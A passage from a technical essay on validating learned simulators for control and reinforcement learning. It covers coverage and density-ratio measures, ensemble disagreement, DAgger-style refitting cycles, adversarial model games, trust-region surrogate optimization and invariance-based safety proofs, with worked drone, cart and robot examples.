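In the aluminum example, coverage by this measure rose with every batch. A new test can only shorten distances and enlarge the hull, so the rise is not evidence that the simulator's error fell. Returns also diminish as tests accumulate. In a ten-dimensional example, going from one test to three added more coverage than going from 75 to 200. For eight or more dimensions, Egeberg treated the whole domain as extrapolation, which removes the distinction the penalty was meant to introduce.

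A uniform grid gives every part of the domain equal weight, but a policy visits some parts more than others. Engineers can use the same formula to average over the states the policy visits instead. For the drone policy, this gives 0.71, compared with 0.38 on the uniform grid.

### Density ratios

Visit frequencies matter too. The coverage constant is the largest value of the density ratio,

r(s, a) = (how often the policy visits that state and action) / (how often the data do),

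but the ratios at individual points are more informative. If eᵢ is the simulator's one-step error at the i-th of n validation measurements and rᵢ is the ratio there, then

(1/n) × (r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + ... + rₙeₙ)

estimates the average error that the policy meets.

A common way to estimate r is to mix equal numbers of state-action pairs from the policy and from the data, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a pair came from the policy, the estimate of r is p/(1 − p). This requires samples from both sources but no formula for either distribution.

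In the earlier two-region example, the ratio is 400 in region R and about 0.6 elsewhere. If one of 1,000 measurements falls in R, the weighted average is about 0.20, which is correct. It is 0.40 if two fall in R and 0.0006 if none do, which is lower even than the average error on the data. When none do, the ratios average 0.6 over the data instead of the expected 1, which is a warning sign.

Reweighting the validation data cannot recover errors in states where nobody measured them. At the center of the drone's square, the policy's density is positive and the data's is zero, so the true ratio of policy density to data density is infinite. A classifier used to estimate this ratio will usually still return a finite number there, but that number depends more on the classifier's design than on where the drone flies.

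### Leverage and the extrapolation grade

Some simulators are linear in features, meaning that they add up known functions of the state and action, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient. For these, statisticians have an exact measure of how far the data determine a prediction. Write φ(x) for the list of feature values at x, and Φ for the table of such lists over all the data. The leverage of x is

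h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x).

If the measurements contain independent noise of variance σ², the fitted prediction at x has variance σ²h(x).

For the drone with three features (a constant, forward speed and climb rate), the leverage is 0.25 at the center, 0.75 at each of the four tests, and 0.80 at (1.05, 1). By this measure, the simulator's best-supported prediction is at the center, the state farthest from all data. This is correct if the real drone's behavior is linear, because the prediction at the center averages the four measurements and much of their noise cancels.

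The answer changes if the engineers add the square of the speed as a feature. At the tested speeds of 0 and 1, speed equals its square, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two. The matrix ΦᵀΦ then has no inverse, and the data are consistent with any prediction at the center.

The extrapolation grade, which is common in simulations of atoms with learned forces, uses similar algebra. With m features, the method selects the m data points whose feature lists differ most, as measured by the determinant of the matrix they form. It then writes φ(x) as a weighted sum of those lists, and the grade is the largest absolute weight. A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation. With the drone's original three features, the grade is 0.5 at the center and 1.05 at (1.05, 1).

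Both measures use only the positions of the data, not the measured outcomes, so they cannot detect that the features are wrong. If the drone vibrates at medium speeds and no feature represents this, the leverage at the center is still 0.25.

### Whether the tests exercise what the application depends on

A test run under conditions like the application's can still provide little information about the quantity that matters, and a laboratory test that looks nothing like the application may determine the one parameter the application depends on. Hamilton and Hills, in *Relation of validation experiments to applications*, therefore compare sensitivities rather than conditions to judge whether a suite of experiments adequately tests the model of the application.

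Hills and Leslie (2003), in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, explain the approach. They call the quantity that determines whether a design succeeds the decision variable. It might be the temperature of a component or the stress at a point that no sensor can reach. They calculate how strongly each model parameter affects the decision variable and each measurement, and choose weights for the measurements so that the weighted combination responds to the parameters as the decision variable does. In its simplest form, this means finding weights wᵢ such that, for every important parameter αⱼ,

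sum over measurements i of wᵢ × ∂yᵢ/∂αⱼ = ∂d/∂αⱼ,

where yᵢ is a measurement and d is the decision variable. If no weights satisfy these equations, the application depends on something that the experiments do not test.

Suppose the drone's engineers want to predict the battery charge used on a fast delivery flight. They calculate how much each flight's charge changes when motor efficiency or drag changes by 1%:

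| Flight | Effect of motor efficiency | Effect of drag |
|---|---|---|
| Hover test | 2 | 0 |
| Slow test | 1 | 0.1 |
| Medium-speed test | 1 | 2 |
| Fast delivery (application) | 1 | 3 |

The hover test alone cannot cover the application, because no multiple of 0 equals 3. Combining the hover and slow tests covers it mathematically, with weights of −14.5 and 30, but those weights would amplify independent measurement noise about 33 times. Replacing the slow test with the medium-speed test changes the weights to −0.25 and 1.5, which amplify the noise only 1.5 times. Hills and Leslie check the combined uncertainty in the same way. If it exceeds what the application can tolerate, the experiments lack the resolution to support validation.

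Since these calculations use only the simulator, engineers can compare possible experiments before running any of them. Distance-based designs also allow this, but they take less account of the application. Egeberg notes that tests spread throughout the domain tend to reduce the average error, while tests near its boundaries tend to reduce the largest error. He also considers designs that add tests in batches and balance exploring empty parts of the domain with returning to places where the estimated error is most uncertain.

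The sensitivity method cannot detect a phenomenon that is missing from the simulator. Such a phenomenon has no parameter and therefore no sensitivity, so the equations can balance perfectly without it. Hills and Leslie acknowledge that the approach needs some assurance that the experiments represent all the physics that matters in the application. The analysis is also first-order, so it holds only for small changes in the parameters. If a new policy depends on different parameters, engineers have to repeat the calculation.

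### Disagreement within an ensemble

For neural networks, the most common measure is disagreement. Engineers train several models on the same task, with different random starting values or different resamples of the data, and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple version for M models f₁, ..., f_M with mean prediction μ:

u(s, a) = (1/M) × sum over models m of ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

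Where data are plentiful, the models are forced to agree. Where data are sparse, each model extrapolates differently and their predictions diverge. Frauenknecht and colleagues use this to define a trusted region as all states and actions where disagreement is below a threshold. They state that this requires the models to have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics.

Without that condition, the models can agree on a wrong answer. If each one fits a flat plane to the four drone tests, they will all agree at the center, whether or not the drone vibrates there. More flexible networks may disagree there, but how much they disagree depends on their design as well as their error.

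*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how well disagreement predicts actual error in a published simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator is an ensemble of five networks, and the test used ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Over simulated runs of up to 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means that they always rise and fall together. Disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

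However, the disagreement was far too small. At one step, the average error was 8.3 times the ensemble's spread. Only 16% of errors were smaller than the spread, compared with about 68% if the spread had matched normally distributed errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were smaller.

Singh attributes part of the shortfall to the design of the networks. The five networks share 89% of their parameters, and after each step they all continue from the same average prediction, so their differences cannot build up. Letting each network continue from its own prediction raised the share at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. In models that Singh rebuilt and ran the same way, fully independent networks reached 48% on unseen episodes, compared with 42% for networks with shared parameters. Multiplying the spread by a constant does not correct it, because the required factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100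 steps. An engineer can therefore use the disagreement between networks to decide which states to test first, but a threshold on it does not correspond to a fixed level of error.

These results come from recordings of one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so they do not show how disagreement behaves in the states an optimizer would reach. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested world models away from their usual data. The "real" system was a physics engine simulating a two-legged runner, so Vakalis could execute any action sequence and measure the error. For a family of five models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a further experiment, the correlation weakened as the starting situations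 became less familiar, and also as the actions became less familiar.

The length of a simulated run matters as well as how unfamiliar its states are. *Biased Dreams*, a 2026 study of world models that predict a compressed internal description of the scene, found that disagreement stopped tracking the accumulating error in long runs, which led the models to overestimate rewards. Low disagreement in a long run is therefore weak evidence that the policy's predicted score is right.

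### The simulator under test predicts the policy's visits

Any coverage measure that uses the policy's states requires a list of those states, which engineers usually get by running the policy in the simulator. Errors in the simulator therefore cause errors in the list. For example, if the simulator doesn't model foot slip, a simulated walking robot stays upright and close to the recorded data, while the real robot slips, falls over and enters states that the coverage calculation didn't include.

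Vakalis found that, for all five models and under both task and random actions, the predicted outcomes tended to move toward the training data and away from the outcomes that the physics engine produced. Coverage calculated from those predictions would have made the policy appear closer to familiar states than it was.

The earlier bound on the value gap holds even if the simulator visits the wrong states, because it requires the actual one-step error at each of those states, and that error would include the effect of the slip. A coverage measure relies instead on measurements from nearby states. If the robot's foot held in a similar test, the step counts as covered even if the foot would slip at this step, and the real robot may never reach the simulated states that follow.

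### Distance from the data is not error

A state's distance from the data does not determine whether a simulator is accurate there. Hills and Dowding note that models based on physical laws generally deserve more confidence in extrapolation than curves fitted to data, because experts expect the laws to hold in the new conditions. The laws of motion that predict a slow throw also predict one twice as fast, if air resistance is small. But a sled simulator with excellent data on dry concrete may fail a centimeter away, where ice begins.

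Romero proposes judging extrapolation by how often a model needs recalibration as conditions change. If its parameters stay valid over a wide range, a long extrapolation may be reasonable, but if they need constant adjustment, even a short one is risky. He knew of no method for measuring that rate. NAFEMS likewise concludes in *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* that no single metric shows when an extrapolation goes too far, and notes that engineering programs increasingly rely on structured expert judgment.

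Vakalis compared disagreement and distance from the training data as indicators of error. For three models of one type, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.78 with error, while distance had 0.52. For three models of another type, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.14. Combining the two signals slightly improved the ranking in the family of models Vakalis used to develop the combination. The combination did slightly worse than disagreement alone when applied without changes to the two types above, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.39. A coverage score that works for one simulator therefore needs retesting before engineers use it for another.

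Combining signals into one score can also hide what went wrong. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) separates motions that contradict a learned model from motions that only differ from recorded behavior. A new but feasible maneuver belongs only in the second group. The paper tested 700 ordinary and 5,250 artificially altered sequences from a task in which a robot pushes a block. Comparing sequences with the model's predictions gave the altered sequence a higher score than the ordinary one in 98.2% of pairs. Using the largest of several different signals as the score lowered this to 95.7%. These figures measure how well the scores detect altered recordings, and a motion that agrees with the model's predictions may still be impossible if the model is wrong.

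Even a measure that predicted overall error perfectly could miss the error that affects the score. In three of the models that Vakalis tested, changing an action shifted the predicted internal description in nearly the right direction overall. When an optimizer rewards speed, the part of the shift that represents the runner's speed matters most, but in these models that part was almost unrelated to the real change and about twice as large as it should have been.

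## Proofs about repeating the cycle of optimizing, testing and refitting

Coverage measures can suggest where a simulator needs testing, but checking its accuracy there requires data from the real system. Engineers therefore run the optimized policy on the real system, refit the simulator to what they observe, and optimize again. Theorists have proved guarantees for several versions of this cycle. None of the proofs requires the simulator to become perfect, and some hold even if the policy never stops changing.

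### Pooling the data from every round

Ross and Bagnell adapt a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which researchers first used to train policies that imitate experts. It needs an exploration distribution ν, which is a fixed source of states and actions that good policies are likely to visit, such as expert demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. The optimizer finds a policy πᵢ for the current simulator.
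2. Engineers collect new measurements from the real system, half from ν and half from running πᵢ.
3. They add these to a pool of data from all earlier rounds.
4. They fit the next simulator to the whole pool.

After N rounds, the engineers can keep the policy with the best real score or use a mixture policy, and the theorem covers both. A mixture policy picks one of the N policies at random before each run and follows it to the end.

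The proof compares πᵢ with any policy π′ that we would like to match, and splits the difference into the same three parts as the proof for fixed data. Let E_ν be the simulator's average one-step error over ν, and Eᵢ its average error over the states and actions that πᵢ really visits. The simulation lemma then gives

J(π′) − J(πᵢ) ≤ (optimizer's shortfall) + h(h−1) × [c(π′) × E_ν + Eᵢ].

With a single fit, the bound had to include the coverage constant c(π̂) of the optimized policy π̂. In DAgger the engineers run πᵢ, so Eᵢ enters the bound directly and needs no such constant. Since half the new data come from each source, the average error on them is (E_ν + Eᵢ)/2. A coverage constant is never below 1, so the square bracket is at most 2c(π′) times that average. Averaging over all rounds gives

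J(mixture) ≥ J(π′) − (average shortfall) − 2c(π′) × h(h−1) × (average error on new data).

The best of the N policies is at least as good as the mixture. The bound for fitting once had the factor c(π̂) + c(π′), which is now 2c(π′). In the two-region example, c(π̂) was 400. If ν comes from a good policy's surroundings and c(π′) is 2, the factor falls from 402 to 4.

The constant c(π′) remains because the optimizer avoids a good maneuver that model errors make look bad, so running its choices cannot reveal those errors. The exploration half of the data is meant to find them. Ross and Bagnell consider the even split crucial when the model class is misspecified, because a fitting procedure may fit the exploration data poorly if they are only a small part of the pool. If the exploration share were 1%, the factor 2c(π′) in the bound would become 100c(π′).

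### Why the error on new data has to fall

The engineers test each simulator on data from a policy that nobody had run when they fitted it, so its error on those data is a validation error. The optimizer might seem able to keep this error high by choosing a policy that goes somewhere new each time.

Online learning theory covers this situation. In each round, a learner makes a prediction, and then an opponent, who may know the learner's method, chooses the data. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen in hindsight. A method is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does. Over N rounds, the average typically falls in proportion to 1/√N, and in ideal cases almost as fast as 1/N.

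For many model classes, including linear models, refitting to the whole pool is a no-regret method if the engineers add a small penalty that keeps the parameters from jumping about. Ross and Bagnell treat the optimizer as the opponent, and their theorem follows:

J(mixture) ≥ J(π′) − (average shortfall) − 2c(π′) × h(h−1) × [(best simulator's average error on the pool) + (average regret)].

The best simulator here is the single member of the model class that fits the pooled data best. If the class contains the true dynamics, that simulator's error is zero and the whole expression in square brackets tends to zero.

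Suppose that a simulator has 20 flawed regions. In each round, the optimizer finds a new one and spends 40% of its time there, where the one-step error is 0.5, and the refit then repairs that region. The policies' average error is 0.2 for the first 20 rounds and zero afterwards, because no flaws remain to exploit. Averaged over all rounds, the error is 0.04 after 100 rounds and 0.004 after 1,000. Even if the number of flaws is unlimited, the no-regret property can still hold if data from one region also improve the fit in others, as they do when a few parameters govern the whole simulator.

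The guarantee may require very small errors. At a horizon of 100 steps, h(h−1) is 9,900. If c(π′) is 2, the average error on new data must be below about 0.000025 for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most one point out of 100. For a system with finitely many states and a class of simulators that contains the true dynamics, Ross and Bagnell show that the number of measurements needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon and the square of the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of states matters because their simulator has a separate parameter for every possible transition. They also analyze a class of kernel-based simulators for which the amount of data needed depends on a limit on the simulators' complexity, regardless of the number of states.

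### A simulator can settle while the policy does not

The theorem does not cover the last round's policy, which engineers would most naturally keep. That policy can fail. For example, a delivery robot can take a long dry route or a shortcut across a wet floor, where it slips. The true friction coefficient is 0.6 on the dry floor and 0.2 on the wet floor, but the simulator has only one coefficient, which refitting sets to the average of the pooled measurements. The optimizer takes the shortcut whenever the coefficient is at least 0.5. The exploration data come from the dry route.

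The first simulator has a coefficient of 0.6 from earlier tests, so the robot takes the shortcut. Half of the new measurements are dry and half are wet, which gives a coefficient of 0.4 and sends the robot along the dry route. That round adds only dry measurements, so the coefficient rises to 0.5 and the robot returns to the shortcut. The refitted coefficients are 0.4, 0.5, 0.47, 0.5, 0.48, 0.5 and so on. The swings shrink, but the robot alternates between the routes forever. The deployed policy will slip if engineers stop after six rounds but not if they stop after seven.

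This does not contradict the theorem. No single coefficient fits both floors, so even the best simulator's error on the pool never becomes small. If the simulator had a separate coefficient for the wet floor, refitting after the first shortcut would correct it, and the alternation would not begin.

Ross and Bagnell add the condition that the policies' visit distributions eventually stay within a total variation distance τ of some fixed distribution, and prove that the last policy then ends up at most 2hτ worse than the mixture. They do not guarantee that the distributions settle this way, but the last policy often did as well as the others in their helicopter simulations.

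The guarantee is that either the procedure finds good policies or no simulator in the class has a low error on the pooled data. In the second case, the engineers can tell from the large error that they need a better model class, a warning they would not get from fitting the simulator only once.

### A weak planner

The bound also includes the optimizer's average shortfall, which more data will not reduce. In *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, Talvitie (2015) points out that optimizers for complex problems are rarely near-optimal and shows that DAgger may perform poorly with a weak optimizer. He derives a variant for Monte Carlo planning that does far better in some cases where DAgger fails.

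A simple Monte Carlo planner tries each action in the simulator, continues each trial with a fixed rule called the rollout policy, and takes the action whose trials score best on average. The rollout policy may be much cruder than the resulting plan. If it acts at random, the trials pass through states that the real system never enters under the plan. DAgger collects half its data where the plan goes, so it may leave errors uncorrected in the states that determine the planner's choice. The simulator can then have low error along the real path while the planner makes a bad decision at every step.

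### Searching for the largest value gap

DAgger produces a good policy without necessarily producing a simulator that engineers can trust for the next policy. Dann and colleagues aim for a simulator that scores every policy accurately. They formulate this as a game,

minimize over simulators: the largest |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| over all policies π.

One player picks a simulator, and the other looks for the policy with the largest gap between its simulated and real value. An ordinary optimizer looks only for a high simulated score, so it would avoid a good maneuver that the simulator underrates. The second player could find that maneuver, because it searches for errors in either direction. If the largest gap became small enough, the cycle of optimizing, testing and refitting would end for all of these policies at once.

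Their first theorem uses regret again. In each round the opponent chooses a policy and the simulator player supplies a simulator. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the real transitions along that policy's path, which is low when the simulator assigns high probability to what happens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the loss averaged per step, the bound is

average value gap ≤ h(h−1) × √( ½ × [(best simulator's average loss) + (average regret)] ).

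As printed, this bound can stay above zero even for a perfect simulator, because the log-likelihood loss includes the entropy (randomness) of the true dynamics as well as the simulator's Kullback–Leibler divergence from them. In their appendix, Dann and colleagues first subtract the entropy and then drop that subtraction. This is valid for discrete states, where entropy is never negative, so dropping the subtraction cannot make the bound smaller.

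The difference can be large. Suppose a robot's foot slips with probability 0.1 on each step and the simulator reproduces this exactly. The value gap is zero, but the entropy is 0.325, so the printed bound at a horizon of ten is 90 × √(0.325/2), or about 36, even though the highest possible score is 10. We can fix this by replacing the best simulator's loss with its divergence, because the entropy is the same for every simulator and cancels out of the regret. The bound then tends to zero if the model class contains the true dynamics. Ross and Bagnell's version already subtracts the true dynamics' own loss.

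Even the repaired bound covers only the policies that the opponent played, each paired with the simulator from its own round. It extends to all policies only if the opponent comes close to finding the worst policy in every round.

Dann and colleagues also argue that log-likelihood is an inefficient loss for this purpose. In their example, the probability of an event is usually 0.25 but occasionally 0.75. If the higher value applies in 10% of rounds, maximum likelihood fits the average, 0.30, and its predictions are off by 0.09 on average. Always predicting 0.25 would reduce that to 0.05. They show that if the higher value becomes rarer as the number of rounds T grows, the excess error under maximum likelihood can shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4), while directly minimizing total variation achieves T^(−1/2). They acknowledge that this disadvantage disappears when all the data come from one fixed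 distribution. The disadvantage matters more for a misspecified simulator, where one parameter, such as the delivery robot's friction coefficient, may have to fit several regions.

### Using the simulator's error as a reward

Finding the policy with the largest value gap is hard, so Dann and colleagues replace it with a more familiar problem. They define an Error-MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system with states, actions and rewards, and this one has the same states, actions and true dynamics as the real system. Its reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error, so a policy scores well by steering the real system to where the simulator is wrong and keeping it there.

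The one-step error here is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If both motions are deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted and true next states. Suppose that moving the starting state by one unit changes a policy's simulated score by at most L. A misprediction of distance d can then change the score by at most L × d, and adding up the errors along the real path gives

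largest value gap of any policy ≤ γ × L × (highest total error that any policy can collect).

Suppose errors are 0.5 meters in region R and a millimeter elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 and L = 2 points per meter. If no policy can spend more than 40% of its time in R, the total error is at most 10 × 0.2006, or about 2.0 meters, so no policy's value gap can exceed about 3.6 points out of 10.

The theorem proves only an upper bound, although the paper calls the result a duality and describes the two problems as formally equivalent. The policy that collects the most error may have no value gap. If the simulator leaves out the static on a background television, an error-seeking policy could earn a high reward by watching the screen. Dann and colleagues recognize that an opponent might similarly spend its time on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over. Their implementation therefore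 adds the ordinary task reward to the error reward, which concentrates the search on competent policies but gives up some protection against unusual ones.

The bound also requires the highest total error that any policy can collect, but a search gives only a lower limit on that total. If an error-seeking policy collects 2 meters of error, a better search might find one that collects 4. A search that stops finding errors is useful evidence about the simulator, but it does not establish the upper bound.

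The constant L may also be hard to bound. Dann and colleagues prove that it exists if the rewards and dynamics change gradually and if neighboring simulated paths, including the policy's reactions, spread apart by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. For γ = 0.99, the paths can spread apart by at most about 1% per step. A walking robot whose foot either catches a ledge or just misses it would fail this condition, but L could still exist because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

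### What converges in the game

The algorithm alternates between training a neural network, called a critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones and training the simulator to produce next states that the critic can't tell from real ones. The critic also provides an estimate of the simulator's error at each state and action, and the next batch of data comes mostly from states and actions where this estimate is high. The output is the average of the simulators from all rounds, which mixes their predicted distributions equally at each state and action.

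One theorem bounds the largest value gap of this averaged simulator after a finite number of rounds:

largest value gap ≤ γ × L × κ × [(critic's average estimate of the error on the data) + (critic's own error)].

The coverage constant κ has to hold for every policy and for the data of every round. Dann and colleagues call this assumption strong. The active data collection was supposed to achieve good coverage, so the theorem assumes much of what engineers would want it to prove. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the sampling rule, which collects no data where the estimated error is zero. This is harmless if the simulator really is perfect there, but if the critic has no data from those states, its estimate may be wrong, and neither player has an incentive to visit them.

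A second theorem drops the coverage assumption. The opponent now chooses a data distribution d directly, and the payoff is

(simulator's average error over d) − λ × KL(d, u),

where u is a reference distribution chosen in advance and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The opponent wants a high payoff but pays a penalty, set by λ, for moving away from u. If both players use no-regret methods, their averaged choices approach a saddle point, where neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. The distance from the saddle point is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets.

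λ determines how much protection a saddle point offers. For a given simulator, the opponent's highest possible payoff is exactly λ × ln(average over u of exp(error/λ)). In the two-region example, suppose 0.1% of u lies in R, where the error is 0.5, and the error elsewhere is 0.001. With λ = 0.01, the highest payoff is 0.43, close to the worst error. With λ = 0.1, it is only 0.015, because the penalty for concentrating on R nearly cancels the gain. The game can therefore reach a low value while the simulator is still badly wrong in a small region.

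We can still bound each policy's average error, which is at most the highest payoff plus λ times the divergence of the policy's visits from u. For the policy that spends 40% of its time in R, the divergence is 2.09, so with λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.015 + 0.209, or about 0.22. Its true average error is 0.20. If a policy enters states that u excludes, its divergence is infinite and this gives no bound on its error.

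Dann and colleagues claim that this convergence rules out cycling, but it does so only for the averages. The individual simulators and data distributions may continue to alternate, as the delivery robot's route did while its friction coefficient settled. The proof also treats the loss as convex in the simulator's predictions, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so ordinary training may not have the no-regret property. For their final simulator, Dann and colleagues fit a separate network to the collected data with an ordinary log-likelihood loss, instead of using an average or the simulator from the game. They report that this can help generalization, but the theorem does not cover it.

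### Checking each proposed improvement

Aircraft designers encountered a similar problem long before learned simulators became common. Their accurate computations were too slow for an optimizer that needs thousands of evaluations, so they optimized a faster approximation. *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* (Alexandrov) warns that an improvement in the approximation doesn't guarantee an improvement in the accurate computation. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1997) presents a procedure that converges to a solution of the original problem.

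The procedure limits how far the optimizer may move before someone checks the result. In a typical version, engineers first adjust the approximation so that its score and slope match the true ones at the current design. The optimizer then looks for the best design within a permitted distance, known as the trust region. The engineers evaluate that design accurately and calculate

ratio = (actual improvement) / (predicted improvement).

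A common rule is to reject the design if the ratio is below 0.1 and accept it otherwise. After a rejection, the next step can be at most half as long as the failed one. After an acceptance, the permitted distance doubles if the ratio is above 0.75 and otherwise stays the same.

A design has one setting, x, between −3 and 3, and its true score is 6x − x³. The engineers start at x = 0 with a permitted distance of 3, and their approximation is 6x − x², which has the correct score and slope at zero. It predicts that the best design is at x = 3, where the score improves by 9, but the true score there is −9. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is −1, so they reject the design and reduce the distance to 1.5. After each accepted step, they correct the approximation's score and slope at the new design and keep its curvature.

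| Test | Current x | Proposed x | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | −9 | −1 | Reject, reduce distance to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 5.63 | 0.83 | Accept, double distance to 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.14 | −0.30 | −2.1 | Reject, reduce distance to 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.313 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.1 | Reject, reduce distance to 0.09 |
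| 5 | 1.5 | 1.406 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.51 | Accept, keep distance |

After five tests the score is 5.6566, and the peak near x = 1.414 has a score of 5.6569.

The procedure can only settle on a design where the slope is zero, which mathematicians call a stationary point and which is usually a local optimum. The approximation has the correct slope at the current design, so if that slope is not zero, the improvement it predicts over a short step is roughly proportional to the step's length. Its error is proportional to the length squared if the scores are smooth, so halving the step roughly halves the error relative to the predicted improvement. As the step shrinks, the ratio of real to predicted improvement eventually comes close enough to 1 for the engineers to accept a step that improves the design.

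The highest score in the example is 9, at x = −3. The procedure never tests this design, because the approximation gives it a very low score. Unlike DAgger, the procedure has no exploration data that might correct such an error.

Measuring slopes on a physical machine is also difficult. Estimating the slope for a 100-parameter policy by changing one parameter at a time takes at least 101 runs, and measurement noise can hide a small improvement. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) extends the approach to problems without derivatives. Engineers can propose designs with an approximation or any other heuristic, and the procedure still converges to stationary points. In the original setting, "actual" means the result of the expensive computation. If that computation is wrong about the real aircraft, the procedure converges to a design that benefits from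 those errors.

### What "the cycle ends" means

The proofs differ in what settles down, and so in what engineers may still have to check afterwards:

| Procedure | What settles | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Average loss of score compared with well-covered policies, down to a level set by the model class | A policy that keeps changing |
| Dann and colleagues | Averaged simulator and averaged data distribution | Large errors far from the reference distribution |
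| Alexandrov and colleagues | The design, where small changes no longer help | A much better design elsewhere |

These results are consistent with the theorem that almost every imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, because a bound on lost score allows reversals that lose little score. The trust-region example still contains one after the fifth test. The refitted approximation peaks at x = 1.440 and ranks that design above the current one at x = 1.406, whose true score is higher by less than 0.003 points. The approximation also ranks the current design above x = −3, whose true score is more than 3 points higher, but the guarantee of a local optimum does not depend on designs so far away.

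In DAgger, the optimizer may exploit every simulator in the sequence. The theorem limits the average loss, so if the limit is 0.1 points, reversals that lose less than that can continue forever. An engineer who wants to stop the cycle therefore has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, because the cycle may never produce a simulator without reversals.

These guarantees also don't account for losses during testing. The trust-region procedure rejected the design at x = 3 only after testing it and getting a score of −9. DAgger has to run every round's policy on the real system, and an average over 1,000 rounds can look excellent even if the helicopter crashed in the first 20.

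## Proofs that keep the optimized system inside the validated region

Engineers can restrict the optimizer to policies that cannot take the system out of the validated region, instead of validating the simulator wherever the optimizer goes. If they can enforce this restriction, they don't need to know how accurate the simulator is elsewhere.

### The invariance argument

Let V be the validated region, and suppose the simulator's one-step error, measured as a distance, is at most e everywhere in V. Inside V, the real system then behaves like the simulator plus an unknown disturbance of at most e per step. Suppose also that the policy has been shown in the simulator to take every state in V to a next state that is still in V after we add any disturbance of up to e.

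The real system starts in V. Whenever it is in V, the simulator's error is at most e, so the system's true next state is one that the test allowed for and is therefore also in V. By induction, the system stays in V at every later step. Control engineers call such a region robustly invariant. Because the proof involves only states in V, it holds however wrong the simulator is elsewhere.

As an example, let x be a cart's distance in meters from the middle of its track, and let V be |x| ≤ 1. The policy moves the cart a fifth of the way back to the middle at each step, so the simulator predicts 0.8x. The real cart follows

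x′ = 0.8x + w, with |w| ≤ e.

If e = 0.1, the next state is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 meters from the middle, and the cart never leaves V. If e = 0.3, the cart could move from 1 to 1.1, where nobody has measured the error, and the induction fails. The cart may still stay in V, since the disturbances may never push it outward that hard, but the induction no longer proves it. The proof works for errors of up to 0.2.

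The test needs only the simulator and e, so engineers can apply it to a policy before running it. With e = 0.1, a policy that moves the cart to 0.9x just passes, while one that moves it to 0.95x fails, because the cart could reach 1.05. V contains actions as well as states, so the error bound also has to hold for the actions that each policy takes. If the optimizer can choose only policies that pass, the regress ends even if it never settles on one, because no choice creates a need for validation outside V.

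The same reasoning limits how far a simulated run can drift from the real one. Each step adds at most 0.1 meters to the difference between the two positions, while the policy shrinks the existing difference by a fifth. Two runs that start together therefore never differ by more than 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 meters. The simulator may still rank some policies in the wrong order, but if the score changes gradually with position, the policy it ranks first can score only a limited amount below the best one on the real system.

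### Where the error bound comes from

The proof requires e to hold at every point of V, but engineers can only take measurements at finitely many. Suppose they test the cart at 21 positions, 0.1 meters apart, and find errors of at most 0.05. No position in V is more than 0.05 meters from a test. If the error changes by at most L per meter, then

e ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 × L.

The same measurements give 0.1 for L = 1, where the invariance argument works, and 0.3 for L = 5, where it fails. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a quantity can change. The tests cannot establish L, because the error could always have a narrow spike between two of them.

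If the engineers know from physics that L is 5, they can bring e back down to 0.1 with 101 tests spaced 0.02 meters apart. Testing at that spacing is feasible when the state is a single number, but not when it is the twelve numbers that describe a rigid body's motion.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that no method can learn safely unless it assumes something about the system. If the dynamics can jump abruptly, two almost identical policies may behave in completely different ways.

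A statistical assumption can take the place of dense testing. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every state and action, and σ is usually larger farther from the data. Under certain conditions, the true dynamics f satisfy

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β × σ(s, a)

for all states and actions at once, with a probability that the engineers choose. The product βσ then serves as e. The conditions concern the kernel, a formula that determines how strongly the model relates the dynamics at one state to those at another. The true dynamics have to belong to a family of functions that the kernel defines, and the engineers have to know a limit on how complicated they are within that family.

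In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when the kernel is wrong. They fitted Gaussian processes with different kernels to the part of a simulated system that a linear model had left out. With a common kernel, the radial basis function, the model explained 91% of the variation, but its nominal 95% intervals contained only 34% of the test points. Another kernel raised coverage to 74.5%, and a quadratic kernel, which matched the true form of the missing part, raised it to 100%. An engineer who judged the first model by its average accuracy would have trusted a value of e that was far too small.

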